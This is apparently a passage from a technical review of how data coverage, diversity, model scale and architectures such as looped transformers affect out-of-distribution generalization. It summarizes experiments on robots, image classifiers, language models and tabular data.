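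*MolmoB0T* (2026) reports a different result for robots trained in simulation. With the total fixed at 50,000 demonstrations, increasing the number of environments had little effect. Increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 in the same 5,000 environments improved the robot's ability to pick up objects. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because even 50,000 demonstrations across 5,000 environments amount to only ten per environment, well below the 50 at which Lin and colleagues' policies stopped improving. Each simulated environment also had several rooms, so a dataset with fewer environments could still contain many different backgrounds. *MolmoB0T* suggests that variety in shapes and interactions mattered more than the visual variety that extra environments supplied.

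The number of environments therefore measures coverage well only if the environments differ in ways that affect the task. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites a 2024 study which found that backgrounds and other well-covered factors stop limiting a robot's performance, while camera position remains the hardest factor. A robot trained on data from a thousand homes could still fail when its camera is mounted differently.

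Variety may also do little for precision. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) describes breadth and precision as largely independent, so a robot can cope with new places and objects while its movements remain only as precise as its training data allows. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) argues for building in an inductive bias, namely knowledge of how contact with the surroundings constrains a movement. It points out that people are so skilled at handling objects that their demonstrations cover only small regions of the possible movements. Collecting demonstrations in more homes would not fix this, because people would make the same skilled movements in each. The paper reports excellent generalization with its own method, but on tasks that depend on contact, where such knowledge is especially useful.

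### Combinations of familiar features

Much of what is new in an unfamiliar home is a new combination of familiar things, such as a known kind of cup on a known kind of table. No dataset can contain every combination, since just ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) examined how many of the combinations an image network must be trained on to generalize to the rest.

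The pictures in the experiment have two labelled features, such as colour and shape. Each feature has n values, and each value appears in k combinations in the training set. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, for example, the network trains on 8 of the 16 combinations. It must then name the colour and shape in pictures of the other 8. Other properties, such as position, vary freely in both sets.

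A ResNet-50 trained from scratch with n = 3 and k = 2 was nearly perfect on familiar combinations. Its accuracy at recognising the digit fell by about 78% on new combinations of colour and digit. The drop was much smaller for some other features, and was only 3% for the orientation of a shape in one dataset.

The researchers tested whether more training pictures would help with n = 3 and k = 1. They quadrupled the number of pictures, but accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on new combinations. This was a very hard test for quantity because, if every square in the training set is red and every red shape is a square, a network can name the shape from the colour alone without making a training mistake. More pictures of red squares can't correct that. The experiment is good evidence that quantity can't replace missing combinations, but it doesn't show how much quantity helps once the combinations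 are more varied.

Greater diversity helped. Accuracy on the missing combinations rose when Uselis and colleagues increased n while keeping the dataset the same size and leaving out one combination for each value. However, this also increased the share of combinations in the training set, from two thirds with n = 3 to nine tenths with n = 10. Accuracy also rose when they increased k with n at its maximum.

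The table shows typical results as coverage increased. For the middle column, the researchers trained a new classifier on the network's internal features, using examples of every combination, to test whether those features contained the necessary information.

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a new classifier given every combination | Original network's accuracy on new combinations |
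|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About the same as guessing |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets |

With moderate coverage, the network's internal representations contained enough information to identify both colour and shape, but its own classifier often got new combinations wrong. Uselis and colleagues relate this to linear factoring. The network represents each picture as a list of numbers, and these representations are linearly factored if the list for a combination is the sum of one list for its colour and one for its shape.

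For example, let red be (1, 0), blue (4, 0), square (0, 1) and circle (0, 5). Adding these gives (1, 1) for a red square, (4, 1) for a blue square and (1, 5) for a red circle. A classifier trained on these three combinations can learn to read colour from the first number, with a boundary at 2.5, and shape from the second, with a boundary at 3. It would then label a blue circle, (4, 5), correctly even though its training data contained none. If the network instead represented blue circles as (2, 2), the classifier would label them red squares. A new classifier trained on all four combinations could still recognise blue circles, as in the middle row of the table.

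Uselis and colleagues proved that with perfect linear factoring, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations would be enough to classify the other 80. The proof also requires the lists for different values to be sufficiently independent, a condition that is harder to meet as the number of values grows.

In the experiments, though, strong linear factoring appeared only after the networks had trained on more than three quarters of the combinations. The theorem explains why the structure is valuable, but it doesn't show how to obtain it from a few examples. Pretraining on large datasets partly helps. A classifier trained on two combinations per value could identify some features from the representations of CLIP or DINOv2 with more than 90% accuracy, but it identified others much less well. CLIP did best on colours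 and DINOv2 on shapes. All the pretrained networks did better than the one trained from scratch, and they improved when the classifier trained on more combinations.

Lin and colleagues used each object in only one environment (k = 1), yet their robots still handled new objects in new places, which may seem to conflict with these results. The difference is probably that the right movement can't be inferred from the room in the way that the shape can be inferred from the colour. The object's position changes between demonstrations, so the robot has to look at the object. The robot's vision network was also pretrained, which may also have helped. Whether a missing combination causes trouble seems to depend on whether its absence creates a shortcut.

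### How wide the training range must be

The limits of coverage are easier to measure on artificial problems, where researchers can control the distance between training and test inputs. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) trained small transformers to predict y for a new value of x from prompts that list points on a line y = a + bx. Two points determine the line, so least squares, the standard method for fitting lines, gives the exact answer for any a and b.

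The researchers trained four networks, drawing a, b and x from ranges of ±1, ±5, ±10 and ±100. They tested all four with x between −1 and 1 and increasingly wide ranges for a and b. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Training range | Test with a and b in ±1 | Test with a and b in ±5 | Test with a and b in ±10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ±1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| ±5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
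| ±10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| ±100 | 2,217.84 | 2,472.45 | 2,092.81 |

Widening the training range from ±1 to ±5 cut the error on the widest test from 27.06 to 1.61. But the network trained on ±5 still became much less accurate beyond its own range, so the wider training mostly moved the point at which it began to fail. On the narrowest test, the error of the network trained on ±5 was small, at 0.01, but over a thousand times that of the network trained on ±1.

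The network trained on ±100 failed badly even though every test was well inside its training range. Naim and colleagues don't attribute this to a limit of the architecture, because the wider range also made the training answers much larger and more variable. With a, b and x all up to 100, a typical answer is in the thousands. An error of 46, the square root of about 2,100, is small compared with such answers, so training does little to reduce it. In the tests, where the answers were at most 20, the same error was worse than always answering zero. A different training procedure might avoid this, for instance by giving small answers more weight.

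Naim and colleagues also trained a network on the two parts of a line separately, using prompts with only constants (y = a) or only slopes (y = bx). On ordinary lines with a and b between −1 and 1, this network's error was 0.11, compared with 0.000009 after standard training. Training on several fixed proportions of a to b reduced the error to 0.01. As with colours and shapes, the network needed training on many combinations of the parts as well as on the parts themselves.

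A network can also learn a general method from only part of the range of tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions with ten inputs. They treated each function's ten weights as a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They drew the training tasks from a cap on this sphere and used a wider cap for each successive network. A cap that extends 90° from its centre covers half the sphere, and one that extends 180° covers all of it.

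When the angle of the training cap was below about 120°, the networks did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks nearly opposite the centre of the cap. The threshold was the same for functions with fewer inputs and for networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers, so deeper networks needed just as much variety.

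However, the share of a sphere that a given angle covers depends on the number of dimensions. A cap of 120° covers 75% of the surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. In the main experiment, then, the networks needed a training range that included nearly all possible tasks before they could handle the rest. The remaining tasks were still quite different from the training tasks, up to 60° from the nearest one.

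Within their own range, networks trained on narrow caps made better predictions than least squares when the prompt contained only a few examples, because they had already learned which functions were likely. A developer who knows that deployment will involve a narrow set of tasks therefore has a reason to train on that set.

The number of distinct tasks mattered separately from their range. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, each on between 4 and 2,048 tasks drawn from caps of different widths. With too few tasks, the networks fitted the training tasks but failed on new ones even inside the cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they succeeded only inside that cap. They needed both many tasks and a wide cap to succeed across the whole sphere.

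The 120° threshold changes with the setup. It rose to about 135° when the researchers added noise to the answers or used a classification problem. For simple nonlinear functions, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how they drew the weights. Household chores and written requests have no comparable angle, so a developer can't use the number to decide when a dataset is varied enough.

Whether varied training helps also depends on the type of shift. In Goddard and colleagues' main experiment, the test tasks' weights pointed in new directions but always had the same overall size as in training. When Naim and colleagues made the coefficients larger, their networks failed. Goddard and colleagues cite other work in which transformers largely failed when the relation between inputs and answers changed, even after training on varied tasks.

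## What larger models and larger datasets change

Collecting data in many conditions takes deliberate effort. A developer can instead gather more data from the sources already in use, or train a larger model, and hope this also helps with unfamiliar inputs.

### Three ways size can help

More parameters, or more data of the same kind, usually raise both in-distribution and OOD accuracy, which moves a model up the line that relates the two.

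A larger model may also need fewer examples to learn a skill, which helps with conditions that are rare in the training data. Suppose a small network needs 5,000 night photographs to recognise cyclists in the dark and a larger network needs 500. A dataset with 1,000 night photographs is then enough for only the larger network.

A larger dataset is more likely to include rare conditions by chance. If a condition makes up a share q of a source, then n examples drawn at random contain qn examples of it on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If a condition appears in one picture in a million, a dataset of 100,000 pictures has about a 10% chance of containing it. A dataset of 10 million almost certainly contains it, with about ten examples on average. If the source never contains the condition, no dataset drawn from it will, however large.

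### Experiments with image models

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied dataset size, training length and network size separately. They pretrained convolutional networks on subsets of ImageNet-21k, which has about 13 million images, then fine-tuned them on the standard ImageNet dataset. They tested the networks on distribution-shifted test sets such as ObjectNet and video frames.

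Increasing the training set from 1 million to 13 million pictures and training from 112,000 to 1.12 million steps lowered OOD error by 20% to 30% for the larger of the two main networks. These reductions are relative, so a 50% error rate would fall to between 35% and 40%. They combine the effects of more pictures and longer training. With the same pictures and number of training steps, replacing ResNet-50 with a deeper network three times as wide lowered error by 5% to 20%. The benefit of the larger network generally grew with more data and longer training. But very long training on only part of ImageNet-21k could make the larger network worse, probably because it overfitted.

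To find out what had improved, Djolonga and colleagues pasted 614 cut-out objects onto 867 backgrounds and varied each object's position, size and rotation. Networks pretrained on more pictures were more evenly accurate across positions, sizes and angles. For example, accuracy improved more for objects near the edge of the picture than for objects in the middle. A larger dataset probably contains more objects in unusual positions, although the researchers didn't count them.

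Some failures had a remedy that needed no new pictures or extra parameters. The usual way of cropping pictures makes objects appear at different sizes in training and testing. Djolonga and colleagues tested the networks at other resolutions and fine-tuned some of them with the cropping used in testing. Both changes often improved accuracy substantially on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. However, they chose the best resolution by looking at the test results, which a developer can't do before deployment.

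Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, compared 100 pretrained image models with 3 million to 600 million parameters. Each of their five datasets was divided into domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, or slides from different hospitals. For each dataset, they fine-tuned every model on all but one domain and tested it on the remaining one. They left models pretrained on billions of web images out of the main comparison because those images might include the test domains.

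The table compares their best models with earlier results for ResNet-50, including results from training algorithms designed to improve OOD accuracy.

| Dataset | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, best special algorithm | Best pretrained model, ordinary training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PACS | 88.1% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| OfficeHome | 62.7% | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| DomainNet | 58.4% | 59.5% | 77.8% |
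| VLCS | 76.4% | 77.5% | 82.2% |

Special algorithms added at most two points, while a better pretrained model added up to 22.7 more. The larger gain can't be attributed to size alone, because the best models were vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which also differed from ResNet-50 in architecture and pretraining data.

Trends within model families give better evidence about the effect of size. In almost every family, larger models had lower OOD error, and each doubling of the number of parameters lowered the error by about the same number of percentage points. ConvNeXt networks and vision transformers also improved when pretrained on more images with the same architecture.

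Larger models and those pretrained on larger datasets were also less overconfident on unfamiliar domains. Naganuma and colleagues measured the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model is right in 70% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, the gap for those cases is 20 points. Because the gap was smaller for larger models, users could rely somewhat more on their confidence to identify doubtful answers.

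EfficientNets were an exception, doing worse on the new domains than expected from their ImageNet accuracy, possibly because their designers used an automated search to find the structure with the highest validation accuracy. Similarly, some newer training recipes for ResNets raised ImageNet accuracy but often lowered OOD accuracy after fine-tuning.

### Learning from fewer examples

*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models that need fewer training examples also have higher effective robustness. This was plausible because a model that reaches the same accuracy with fewer examples has had less opportunity to learn accidental clues. For example, in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the word "cat" happens to be a clue that two sentences contradict each other.

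Liu and colleagues used 14 datasets for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, deciding whether a review is positive, and finding a question's answer in a passage. They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers to 24, on subsets of each training set.

Larger models needed fewer labelled examples in every task, but their average effective robustness rose only for reviews. Among models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens of web text, those trained on more text always needed fewer labelled examples. More pretraining text also raised average effective robustness for reviews and sentence pairs, but not for questions about passages.

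Some failures also didn't show up in the averages. When Liu and colleagues trained on SST-2, which contains single sentences from film reviews, larger models became more accurate on SST-2 but no more accurate on IMDb, which contains whole reviews, so their effective robustness fell. The researchers argue that none of the models had learned to handle longer inputs and that adding parameters didn't change this. Adding some long reviews to the training set would address that gap directly.

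### Parameter count with the training data held fixed

Newer evidence is more favourable to large models. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned language models on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments to predict people's choices in such experiments. In their main comparison, they tested eight Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on new participants in experiments from the training set and on 18 experiments outside it.

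The eight fine-tuned models had nearly the same average loss on familiar experiments, between 0.509 and 0.537 nats (a nat is a unit based on the natural logarithm), but their losses on new experiments ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the loss, before and after fine-tuning.

| Family | Familiar experiments, before | Familiar experiments, after | New experiments, before | New experiments, after |
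|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama-3 | 0.177 | 0.026 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

After fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model with ten times as many parameters assigned about 1% more probability to the choices people made in familiar experiments, but about 11% more in new ones. A developer who tested only on familiar experiments would conclude that the smallest model was good enough.

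The larger models' advantage on new experiments was already present before fine-tuning, so it came from the base models. Oh and Gobet held the fine-tuning data fixed, but other developers had pretrained the base models and may not have trained every size in the same way. Size also didn't make up for kinds of experiment missing from the fine-tuning data. All fourteen fine-tuned models in the full study beat the best model that hadn't been fine-tuned when tested on familiar experiments, but only three did so on new ones.

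Oh and Gobet varied the amount of fine-tuning data separately, keeping all 160 experiments in every subset so that coverage stayed the same. For the 14-billion-parameter model, four successive doublings lowered the loss on familiar experiments by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. More participants in the same experiments would therefore add little.

Larger models' scores also fell less when software split text into tokens in an unusual way. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters scored 44 to 45 on a set of multilingual mathematics problems with ordinary tokens. With unusual tokens, the smallest model's score dropped by 21% and the largest model's by 16%. Because their ordinary scores were nearly equal, the smaller drop is a modest gain in effective robustness.

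*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) offers some theoretical support for such gains. It shows mathematically that the largest change of task simplified transformers can tolerate when learning in context grows with the square root of their capacity, so tolerating twice the change would take four times the capacity. Tests on 21 pretrained language models found the same general trend, but very deep models gained less than predicted.

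A larger model can do worse on shifted data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested classifiers that learn what the inputs in each class look like, instead of learning only the boundary between classes. Larger versions did better on both familiar and shifted data for satellite images and online comments. On tissue slides from a new hospital, however, a smaller classifier clearly beat one 5.5 times as large, probably because the larger one overfit the small training set.

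Overall averages can also hide tasks on which larger models do worse. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models from four families on questions about pictures. They found 375 cases in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one from the same family on a category of question. With so many comparisons, some of these could be due to chance, but 13 categories showed the pattern in more than one family. The study didn't test distribution shift, so it supports only the point about averages.

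A gain on one kind of shift doesn't guarantee a gain on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of two families of language models on several OOD test sets during fine-tuning. After they accounted for in-distribution accuracy, results on two OOD sets sometimes rose together and sometimes moved in opposite directions, depending on the model. The Qwen3 models' better handling of unusual tokens is therefore weak evidence about how they would handle other shifts, such as unfamiliar subjects.

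### How many examples a rare concept needs

Large web datasets contain examples of almost everything, but may contain very few of a particular thing. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, examined how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how many training examples contain it. Developers often call CLIP and similar models "zero-shot" because they can classify pictures without further training on the task. The name can suggest that the categories are new to the model, but the training data may contain thousands of examples of them.

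The researchers collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly objects but also scenes and activities. To count a concept, they searched the captions for its name, after reducing words to their basic forms, and used an image-tagging model to search the pictures. They counted an example only if both searches found the concept. This matters because captions often describe something the picture doesn't show. The caption and picture shared none of the concepts in 5% to 36% of examples, depending on the dataset.

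For CLIP models trained on datasets of 3 million to 400 million pictures, average accuracy rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Suppose a and b are both 10 percentage points. A concept with 100 examples then has an accuracy of 30%, one with 1,000 has 40% and one with 10,000 has 50%. Going from 30% to 40% takes 900 more examples, and going from 40% to 50% takes 9,000 more. Each 10-point gain requires ten times as many examples in total. The line can't continue past 100% accuracy.

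Udandarao and colleagues checked whether near-copies of the test pictures explained this by using Mayilvahanan and colleagues' pruning method to remove the 50 million most similar pictures from a dataset of 200 million. Accuracy fell considerably, but its relation with the logarithm of the count remained. The same relation appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial pictures and captions with a different mix of concepts.

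The formula shows why enlarging a dataset is an inefficient way to handle rare inputs. Making the whole dataset ten times as large adds b points to accuracy on every concept, so the gap between common and rare concepts stays the same. If a concept has 100 examples among 100 million pictures, enlarging the dataset to a billion means collecting 900 million more pictures to get 900 that show the concept. Someone who knows the concept will matter in deployment can collect those 900 directly.

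This comparison assumes that adding examples of one concept has the effect that the trend across concepts suggests. Udandarao and colleagues compared concepts that were already rare or common, without changing the number of examples of any concept. The rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. They include the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which are easier to confuse with similar animals than a dog is with a car.

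Collecting from a different part of the web may not help much. More than two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible counts relative to the size of the datasets. The counts were also strongly correlated across datasets, at 0.63 to 0.97, so a concept that is rare in one web collection is usually rare in the others.

The researchers also built a test set of about 130,000 pictures covering 290 of the rarest concepts. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Among the higher-capacity models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 more points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose. That fits the idea that larger models need fewer examples per concept, but the models also differed in their training data.

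### When more training data makes OOD accuracy worse

More data from the original source can reduce accuracy in deployment, depending on how the developer chooses the final model. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) studied this in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, using eight tabular datasets, in which each example is a row of a table, such as one flight or one bank transaction. The datasets cover cooking times, delivery times, travel routes, weather, market prices, flight delays, bank fraud and search results.

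For each dataset, the researchers trained models on sets of rows that doubled in size from 10,000 to about 5 million, with a final set of around 10 million for most datasets. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, and the test rows never changed. The OOD test rows came from a later period than the training rows in seven datasets and from a separate group of search queries in the eighth. The researchers also held back some rows from the original source for an in-distribution test.

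Developers normally train many versions of a model, with different sizes and settings, and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which is separate from the training and test data. They also use the validation set to decide when to stop training. Rubachev and colleagues compared validation sets from the same source as the training data with validation sets closer to the OOD test data. For flight delays, for example, the training rows covered 2016 to 2022, the OOD validation rows came from 2023 and the test rows came from 2024.

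With OOD validation, more training data generally improved OOD results or left them unchanged. On the weather task, a standard neural network's root mean squared error fell from 1.665 with 10,000 rows to 1.485 with 640,000 and 1.443 with the full training set. On the market price task, improvement mostly stopped at about a million rows.

With in-distribution validation, the results were similar to those with OOD validation up to about a million rows. Beyond that, more training data kept improving the neural network's in-distribution results on weather, flight delays and cooking times but made its OOD results worse. The problem was milder for LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Its OOD results often improved less than with OOD validation, or worsened slightly.

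The training rows and the number of versions tried were the same in both cases, so the difference came from which version the researchers kept. Suppose one version of a flight-delay model uses only lasting patterns, such as longer delays in the evening, and mispredicts 20% of flights from the training years and 22% of flights in 2024. A second version also learns temporary patterns on particular routes, and mispredicts 18% and 25%. Researchers who validate on flights from the training years would keep the second version, because the temporary patterns still hold in those flights. If they validated on flights from 2023, they would probably keep the first, since many of the temporary patterns would have changed by then.

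This would also explain why the problem appears only in large datasets. A network can learn each route's patterns reliably from 10 million flights but not from 10,000, so in the smaller dataset those patterns give it little advantage even on familiar data. Rubachev and colleagues don't test this explanation directly, but they cite earlier work in which noisy labels and irrelevant features had the same effect.

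The matched validation set was small compared with the training set, with 100,000 rows against 10 million in the flight task. This makes OOD validation practical when there are too few labelled deployment examples to train on. It still requires some labelled examples from conditions close to deployment, and choosing a model this way can reduce accuracy on inputs from the original source.

Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 simple neural networks with between about 10,000 and 10 million parameters. Larger networks did better on in-distribution tests for almost every dataset, and their advantage grew with the amount of training data. But on OOD tests, about 100,000 parameters were enough for the best results on most datasets, and adding more brought little or no consistent gain.

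This seems to contradict Oh and Gobet's results, in which larger models had a clear advantage on new experiments. The difference is probably that the larger language models had learned more from broad text during pretraining, whereas the tabular networks could learn only from the rows of one task. When a network has only those rows to learn from, extra parameters mainly help it fit the original source more closely.

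Naganuma and colleagues found that in-distribution validation was adequate for choosing image models, as long as in-distribution accuracy was high. Their results are compatible with those of the tabular study. They fine-tuned on datasets of about 10,000 to 590,000 images, and at those sizes the choice of validation set usually made little difference in the tabular study.

A developer with some matched examples could also add them to the training data. Rubachev and colleagues tested this with TabPFN, a pretrained model that learns in context from labelled rows. They made the shift larger by restricting the training rows, for example to flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic. Adding 5,000 to 40,000 matched rows to the context improved TabPFN's predictions, but its OOD results still got worse as the number of unmatched rows increased. Dilution may explain this, since 40,000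 matched rows make up 80% of a context with 10,000 unmatched rows but only 6% of one with 640,000. A simple neural network that used the matched rows only for validation was generally more stable, and sometimes improved with more unmatched rows. It did about as well with 5,000 matched rows as with 40,000.

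## Where a different architecture changes the result

Larger datasets help with unfamiliar inputs mainly when their sources include some examples of the conditions met in deployment. But some kinds of input have no maximum length. A sum can always have another digit, an expression another pair of brackets, and a chain of reasoning another step. The same rule gives the answer at every length, but every dataset has a longest example. A network's behavior beyond that length depends on its inductive bias, so architecture should matter most there.

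A developer who knows the longest problem users will submit can include examples of that length in the training data, and matching is then the simpler remedy. It isn't always enough, because an ordinary transformer may be unable to learn the longer examples. A 24-layer network performs 24 stages of computation before it produces its next word, whether the question takes 2 steps or 40. A direct answer has to fit into those 24 stages, but the network can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, as in chain-of-thought reasoning.

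### The looped transformer

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, applies the same layers several times:

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾)

Here h⁽ʳ⁾ is the network's internal representation of the input after r loops, and f is the block of shared layers. Four layers looped eight times perform 32 stages of computation with the parameters of only four. The developer can add loops after training without changing any parameters.

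Suppose a network has memorised four facts: Ana's manager is Ben, Ben's is Cara, Cara's is Dev and Dev's is Eli. Each layer can do one lookup, and the network must name the person three levels above Ana. In an ordinary three-layer transformer, layer 1 goes from Ana to Ben, layer 2 from Ben to Cara and layer 3 from Cara to Dev. To find the person four levels above Ana, it would need another layer for the lookup from Dev to Eli. A looped transformer with one layer runs that layer three times to reach Dev and a fourth time to reach Eli.

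Loops can also help with short questions. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own parameters, so it needs its own copy of any fact it uses. Suppose the fact that Eli manages Dev appears in training only as a one-step question. Layer 1 can then store it, but nothing in training makes layer 2 store it too. To name the manager of Cara's manager, the model must find Dev in layer 1 and Eli in layer 2, but layer 2 doesn't have that fact. The looped transformer uses the same parameters for both lookups, so the fact is available at every step.

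### Longer chains of lookups

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested both effects on small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts. One experiment used 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-step questions. The researchers left 5% of the facts out of all the two-step training questions, then tested the transformers on two-step questions that combined only those facts.

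A four-layer transformer without loops failed completely, as did an eight-layer one that used as much computation as four layers looped twice. The looped networks learned to answer such questions after about 7,000 passes through the data with two loops and 2,000 with four. The eight-layer network computed the intermediate entity (Dev, in the example above), but only from about its seventh layer, which was too late for another lookup.

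Another experiment tested longer chains. Each question gave a starting entity and a list of relations to follow. Each time a network reached 95% accuracy at one length, the researchers added chains one step longer to the training data, until the network could no longer reach that accuracy. A four-layer network trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 steps. It did badly on longer chains when tested with eight loops, but with more loops it could handle up to 24 steps. Extra loops at test time also took a network trained with six loops from 13 steps to 17, but they didn't help networks trained with four or fewer.

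The eight-loop network had trained on longer chains than the six-loop one, which might explain its advantage. Kohli and colleagues therefore trained both on chains of up to 12 steps. The six-loop network then reached 14 steps, and the eight-loop network reached 19.

Adding layers to an ordinary transformer did not have the same effect. The four-layer version learned chains of only two or three steps. Versions with 8, 16 and 24 layers often learned longer chains, though not as long as looped networks with the same number of stages. The ordinary networks trained on shorter chains than the looped networks did, because the researchers stopped adding steps sooner, but none could answer questions with more steps than it had trained on. The 24-layer network had six times as many layer parameters as four layers looped six times, so parameter count can't explain the looped network's advantage.

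The looped networks also needed varied training data. Networks trained only on two-step chains didn't extrapolate to longer ones, but the ability appeared as the training chains got longer. The main results also depend on starting parameter values that make each loop leave its input unchanged. With conventional random starting values, one of five runs of the same five-loop network gained nothing from extra loops, and the other four gained to varying degrees.

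In an earlier version of Kohli and colleagues' dataset, networks trained on up to 40 steps did well on 80 by using a shortcut. The last few relations in a chain often nearly determined the answer, so the networks could ignore the rest. This can happen when many entities lead to the same one, as when thousands of towns are all in one country. In the final version, each relation connected every entity to a different one, which removed the shortcut, and the networks no longer did well on 80 steps.

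### Supervising each step

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, obtained more reliable extrapolation by combining loops with other changes. Their task was to compute the value of every variable in a set of linked equations, using arithmetic modulo 23. For example, if a = 20, b = 2 and c = 6, then d = a + b = 22 and e = b + c = 8. If f = d × e, its value is 15, the remainder when 176 is divided by 23. They trained the networks on problems with up to 32 variables and tested them on problems with up to 128, counting an answer as correct only if every value was correct.

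The full method had four parts:

- The number of loops grew with the number of dependent steps in the problem.
- During training, the network received the correct values for each loop as well as the final answer. The first loop had to produce the given values, the next loop the values that depended directly on them, and so on.
- After each loop, the method converted the internal representation into definite symbols, such as "the value of d is 22", and built a fresh representation from them. This stopped small errors from accumulating.
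- During training, the researchers occasionally replaced a computed value with a wrong one, so the network learned to correct mistakes.

With all four parts, the network was nearly perfect at every tested size. Ordinary chain-of-thought training worked up to about 40 variables. A version of the network with only loops and step-by-step supervision did better, but its accuracy slowly declined on larger problems. Converting the representation into symbols reduced that decline, and training on corrupted values nearly eliminated it.

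Loops contributed little by themselves. A looped network trained only on final answers failed on all but small problems, even within the training range, and did only slightly better than an ordinary transformer. That network didn't adjust its number of loops to the problem, so the comparison somewhat understates what loops can do. Still, every successful version also learned from the correct intermediate values, which are extra training data, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result.

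### Why extra loops eventually stop helping

In Kohli and colleagues' experiments, running too many loops made correct predictions less confident and sometimes wrong, a problem known as overthinking. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) looked for the cause in Kohli and colleagues' design and in a second looped design, which used as many loops as the input's length required and fed the original input back in at every loop. They trained both on chains of up to 11 steps.

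In the design that fed the input back in, long inputs damaged the representation that held the current entity. On 29-step chains, the network got 5.5% of lookups right between roughly the 12th and 19th steps. Replacing this representation with the one from a shorter run on the same chain raised accuracy to 83.6%, so the network could still do the lookups but had lacked a usable representation of the current entity to start from.

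Kohli and colleagues' design had a related problem. After extra loops, the representation of an intermediate entity still identified that entity correctly 96.9% of the time, but the network's score for the next lookup fell from 0.650 with a fresh representation to 0.038 with the older one. The next loop depended on the form of the information as well as its content.

Neither design recovered reliably from a mistake, so errors built up. If each step has a 1% chance of error and the network never recovers, the chance of completing K steps correctly is 0.99^K, or 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. Liang and colleagues found that the steps also became less reliable as chains grew, which makes the decline steeper.

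They also found cases in which networks extrapolated without following the intended steps. In one task, each step multiplied the current number by a given value, added 1 and kept the remainder after division by M. Suppose M is 50 and the multipliers are 10 and then 5. A starting number s becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6, which leaves a remainder of 6 whatever s was. A network can therefore get the right answer without using anything from before those two steps. If M is prime, no non-zero multiplier loses information in this way. The design that fed the input back into the network extrapolated for all five composite values of M that the researchers tried, but for only one of the three primes.

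In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) mathematically derived a limit on how many loops are useful. They trained a simplified looped transformer to decide which pairs of points in a graph have a path between them, using three loops and chains of four points. With six loops, it classified every pair correctly in chains of 16 points. With fewer loops it missed some connections, and with more it reported connections that didn't exist.

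Each loop triples the number of steps over which information has spread through the graph. However, training for a fixed number of loops K also leaves a small bias towards treating all pairs alike. The fraction of the useful signal that remains after t loops is

(1 + δ/κ)^(−(3ᵗ − 1)/(3ᴷ − 1))

where δ is the error left after K loops of perfect spreading, and κ is the average number of separate groups of points in a training graph, minus one. For example, let δ/κ = 0.01 and K = 3. The network keeps 99% of the signal after three loops, 76% after six and only 8% after eight. A bias too small to notice at the training depth can therefore ruin the answer a few loops later. Training with more loops reduces the bias and widens the useful range, though it can also slow training down. The formula applies to a much simpler network than a language model, but it shows how overthinking can arise even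 when training has gone perfectly.

A looped network needs a rule for when to stop. Kohli and colleagues stopped the computation when another loop barely changed the predicted probabilities and the prediction was fairly confident. Stopping as soon as the probabilities settled, without the confidence condition, often ended the computation too early.

### A design that fixes most of the method in advance

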